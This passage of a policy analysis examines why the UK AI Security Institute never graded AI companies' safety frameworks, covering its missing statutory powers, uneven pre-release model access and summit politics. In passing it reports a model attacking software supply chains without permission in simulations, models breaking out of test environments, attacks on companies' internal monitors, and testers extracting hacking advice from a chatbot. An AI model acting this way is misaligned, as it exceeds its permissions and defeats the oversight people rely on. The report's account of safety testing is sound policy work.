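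Nuclear regulators have even more control. A company needs a licence to run a nuclear plant in Britain, and the licence requires it to write a safety case arguing that the plant is safe. Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation assess the argument and can withhold permission for steps such as loading fuel. The company mostly chooses how to make its case, so the regulator can judge a design without dictating it. But the regulator has decades of experience with reactors, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI.

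AISI has no such power. Its founding paper says that it "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In January 2025 Clark told MPs that the government would introduce binding requirements for the companies developing the most powerful models and put the institute on a permanent footing. Ilott and Leung had called a statutory footing critical to the institute's power and independence. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to halt a release among the gaps in British law.

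The missing mandate explains why no British official could reject a framework, but not why none published an opinion of one, which requires no statute. Among the AI laws, the EU's offers the best test of whether officials with a mandate will judge content, because EU officials have both a standard and, since August 2026, the power to demand access to a model. They have had that power for only four months, which is too short to draw a conclusion.

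### Access to unreleased models

A nuclear regulator can withhold something a company needs, whereas AISI needs unreleased models that companies can refuse to hand over.

In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models had yet to give AISI access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The AI Safety Newsletter names the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and says that only Google DeepMind had shared a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". More developers may have given access than Politico counted, because neither they nor AISI necessarily disclose tests of models that the public hasn't heard of.

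Access improved after that, but unevenly.

| Date | Model | Could AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, with its American counterpart |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Yes, with its American counterpart |
| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, only afterwards |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos | Yes, as the only government body outside the US with access |
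| September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes |

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. That seems to conflict with the AI Safety Newsletter, which says Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 without giving AISI any time to test it.

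Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the US wanted to secure its own systems first.

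The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access after all. Narayan said he was "very confident" of this, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In early December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests, on the grounds that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

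If the government publicly graded companies' safety frameworks, AISI might lose access to their models. A company that submits a model gets free expert testing and can fix what the testers find before criminals find it, but it also gives up staff time and risks a leak or a delay. A poor grade would add bad headlines and perhaps a lawsuit, and the company's lawyers would ask why it was still helping. It could legally decline to share its next model. The companies with the worst grades would have the most reason to leave, so AISI might lose access to the models it most needed to test.

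The US testing centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but The Next Web points out that there, too, a company could legally decline to submit a dangerous model.

However, AISI has criticised models by name and kept its access. On 28 September 2026 it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two weeks later the government announced that AISI would continue testing OpenAI's models. The clearest loss of access, which involved Mythos 5.1, fits the White House's policy and doesn't look like a reaction to anything AISI had published.

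This isn't decisive, because companies may mind a technical finding less than a grade. Every lab has flaws in its models, and engineers can fix them, whereas a grade puts one company below its rivals. If officials have avoided grading companies for fear of retaliation, there would be no retaliation to observe.

Dependence on goodwill also can't explain why the government stayed silent about companies with little to offer. Inflection had published no framework by the Paris deadline, and the government could have named it at almost no risk, because AISI had little need to test its next model.

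### Testing models instead of reading policies

AISI may have had more useful work to do than assessing companies' frameworks. Dozens of posts on its blog describe tests of models or tools for testing them, but none of the titles up to October 2026 announces an assessment of a company's framework.

There is a good argument for testing safeguards instead of judging the frameworks that promise them. A framework may promise "robust safeguards" against biological misuse, and a reader can only point out that "robust" is vague, while AISI's testers can try to break the safeguards. They have found major gaps in every leading model they tested, and recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They give the results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. A critical review of the framework would probably not have improved that chatbot nearly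 as quickly.

Governments are also unusually well placed to test models. The AI Security Institute argued in October 2024 that government testers can draw on national security expertise that others lack. Outsiders can grade a framework, but few can safely test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

Some of AISI's testing comes close to reviewing what companies promise. In July 2026, AISI described attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their models. If a framework relies on such a monitor, a successful attack is better evidence that the framework is inadequate than anything in its text.

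But testing can't replace reviewing what a company has promised to do about a dangerous model. AISI also doesn't receive information about how companies train their top models. It keeps much of its research private, and its first trends report gave results from more than 30 models in aggregate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Readers can't use those results to check whether one company kept its promise.

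Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Testing addresses part of that problem, but companies still set their own thresholds and conditions for pausing, and still judged whether these had been met.

### Summits and changes of government

The host of a summit has good reason to judge it by the number of signatories. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill counted the presence of Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and Elon Musk among the successes of the Bletchley summit. At Seoul, Sunak called it "a world first" to have so many leading companies from so many places agree to the same commitments. Much of the value lay in that breadth, and stricter terms might have left him with fewer signatories. A later list of companies that had broken their commitments would have undermined the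 achievement.

Computer Weekly asked DSIT at the time whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access to models. A spokesperson did not address access, but said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called them "a historic first".

But the follow-up was more serious than this explanation suggests. A government interested only in headlines wouldn't have held the San Francisco conference or published guidance on writing frameworks. And by the time the frameworks were due, Labour was in office. It had no particular reason to protect Sunak's record, and could have blamed any failures on the weakness of what he had negotiated.

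Safety was also losing political support by then. Clark promised binding requirements on 15 January 2025. Within a month France had hosted a summit that was mostly about investment and had no follow-up on the promised frameworks in its programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. On 14 February the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the change reflected a "clearer, more focused remit". Later that year a Labour source told the Guardian that the AI bill was "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*.

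The frameworks arrived in the same weeks that the governments that had asked for them were turning to other issues. That timing fits the missing tally fairly well.

The political explanation fits less well with what happened before and after. Even in 2023, when AI safety was one of the prime minister's favourite subjects, no minister compared the companies' policies with the government's own list. In 2026 the cabinet was discussing safety again, after models had broken out of their test environments, but ministers still published no assessment of a framework. Politics probably delayed the law more than it changed what officials were willing to say about a company's framework.

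### Waiting for practice to develop

Ministers may have held back on purpose. Sunak said at Bletchley that to regulate AI, "we have to have the capability" to test it and understand what it could do, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). His AI minister said no bill was planned for the coming session of Parliament. The UK government had asked for the 2023 policies partly so that companies could share safety practices, which didn't require it to grade the companies.

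Not judging the content was a reasonable plan for 2023, when companies had published hardly any scaling policies. If the government had praised particular content, companies might also have copied it.

But the plan depended on an end point, and ministers didn't set one. Sunak's condition was the ability to test models. A year later, Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI had the expertise, tools and infrastructure to run several testing exercises at once, and that its results gave governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". So by AISI's own account, the state could test models well before the Paris deadline.

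The American bank regulators also waited to judge, but the banks knew that a judgement was coming because they had deadlines for new plans and letters describing the faults in the old ones. British officials may have given AI companies equally frank comments in private. But without a deadline or a published test, a company could not know whether the government would ever judge its framework.
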